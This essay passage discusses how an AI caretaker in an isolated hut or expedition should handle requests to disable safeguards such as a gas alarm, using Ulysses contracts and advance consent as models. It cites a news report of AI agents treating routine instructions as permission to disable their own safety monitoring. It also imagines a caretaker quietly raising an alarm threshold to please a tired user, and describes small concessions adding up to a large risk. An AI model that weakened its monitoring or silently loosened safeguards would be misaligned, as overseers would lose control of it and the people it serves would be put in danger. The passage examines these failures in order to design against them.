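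They should also confirm that the warnings are false. A slow leak could set off the alarm night after night and cause the headaches and poor sleep that she blames on the noise. She should check the air with a second instrument and inspect the stove before changing anything.

If she has no wrist alarm, she might repair the faulty sensor, move her bed, or turn off the stove at night if the hut has safe electric heating. If none of this is possible, silencing the alarm for one night adds a risk of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A competent adult might reasonably accept that for one good night's sleep before a difficult job. The caretaker should still advise against it, and the alarm should turn back on automatically in the morning. If other people sleep in the hut, she can't accept the risk for them.

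### When a complaint is not permission

A caretaker can also give in too easily. At four in the morning the woman says, "I can't stand that noise any more. Please, just let me sleep." She may want the alarm turned off, or she may want sympathy or a repair. A caretaker built to please her could take her words as permission to raise the alarm's threshold, and she might never know.

This is plausible, since ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Microsoft's rule about failing a task would help in the woman's case. If the caretaker can't find a permitted way to help her sleep, it should tell her that it has failed and leave the alarm as it is.

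A clear request should name the safeguard and how long the change will last. The caretaker can repeat it back: "You want the bedroom gas alarm off until seven. If there is a leak before then, nothing will wake you. Is that right?" It should record the change where the person can see it. She should be able to have the alarm turned back on with one word.

It would be safer still if the caretaker couldn't change the alarm at all. The alarm could have a physical switch that she has to get out of bed to use and that resets after one night. In a crew, two people might have to press it. The companion could then sympathize freely, because nothing she said to it could turn off the alarm. The switch would also protect her from a caretaker that decided, for her own good, never to let her turn the alarm off.

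Several small concessions can add up to a large one. For example, a caretaker might make the alarm quieter on Monday, add a two-minute delay on Thursday, and disconnect the sensor nearest the stove the following week. Each step may look harmless compared with the one before. The caretaker should compare every change with the original settings and show the person the total risk.

### Agreements made before departure

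Many of these arguments are easier to have before anyone is tired. An operator and a crew can agree on which safeguards individuals may switch off, which need the whole crew's consent and which nobody can change. They can set a minimum wait between requesting a risky change and getting it, and choose the signs, such as slurred speech, that would make the caretaker question a person's capacity. They should also test the alarms for several nights, since false alarms are easier to fix while an engineer is still there.

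Some people may want to bind their later selves. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song without sailing to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Philosophers and doctors call this kind of agreement a Ulysses contract, after his Latin name. An astronaut who has been depressed before might ask the caretaker to tell the flight doctor if she stops eating, even if she later objects.

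Such an agreement makes more sense when a person can foresee how her judgement might fail than when she doesn't know what isolation will be like. Someone who agreed to a bedroom camera while sitting in an office in June may have learned by January that she can't relax in front of it, so her later wish is better informed. Bedaf and colleagues' participants were right that agreeing to a robot creates some obligation to cooperate with it. But it is easier to accept an obligation to walk to the kitchen than an obligation to be filmed for a year.

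Consent given beforehand may also be less free than it looks. An applicant competing for a place on a mission may agree to almost any terms, and an older woman may accept a robot because her family has told her the alternative is a care home. The operator should therefore offer real choices, explain which conditions it will not drop, and review the agreement after about a month.

The Mental Capacity Act's rules on refusing medical treatment in advance are a useful model. An advance refusal takes effect only once the person has lost the capacity to decide, and she can withdraw it at any time before then. It also doesn't apply in circumstances she didn't anticipate that would have affected her decision. This suggests that a caretaker should normally follow a later wish if the person has capacity, the risk is mainly hers, and her reasons would have made sense to her when she signed the earlier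 agreement. The caretaker should keep to that agreement if the later wish seems to come from the condition the agreement was meant to guard against, or if changing it would put other people in danger.

None of these conditions should apply to a person who wants more protection than she agreed to. If the man who insisted on walking alone wants company in August, the caretaker should help him find it straight away.

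Cases are harder when nobody can be sure of the reason for the later wish. If Richard Byrd had agreed in March that the caretaker would call the main base if his messages became incoherent, his pleas in July to be left alone should not have cancelled that agreement, because either courage or carbon monoxide poisoning might have prompted them. The caretaker could have called the base, told him it had done so, and asked him to open the vent.
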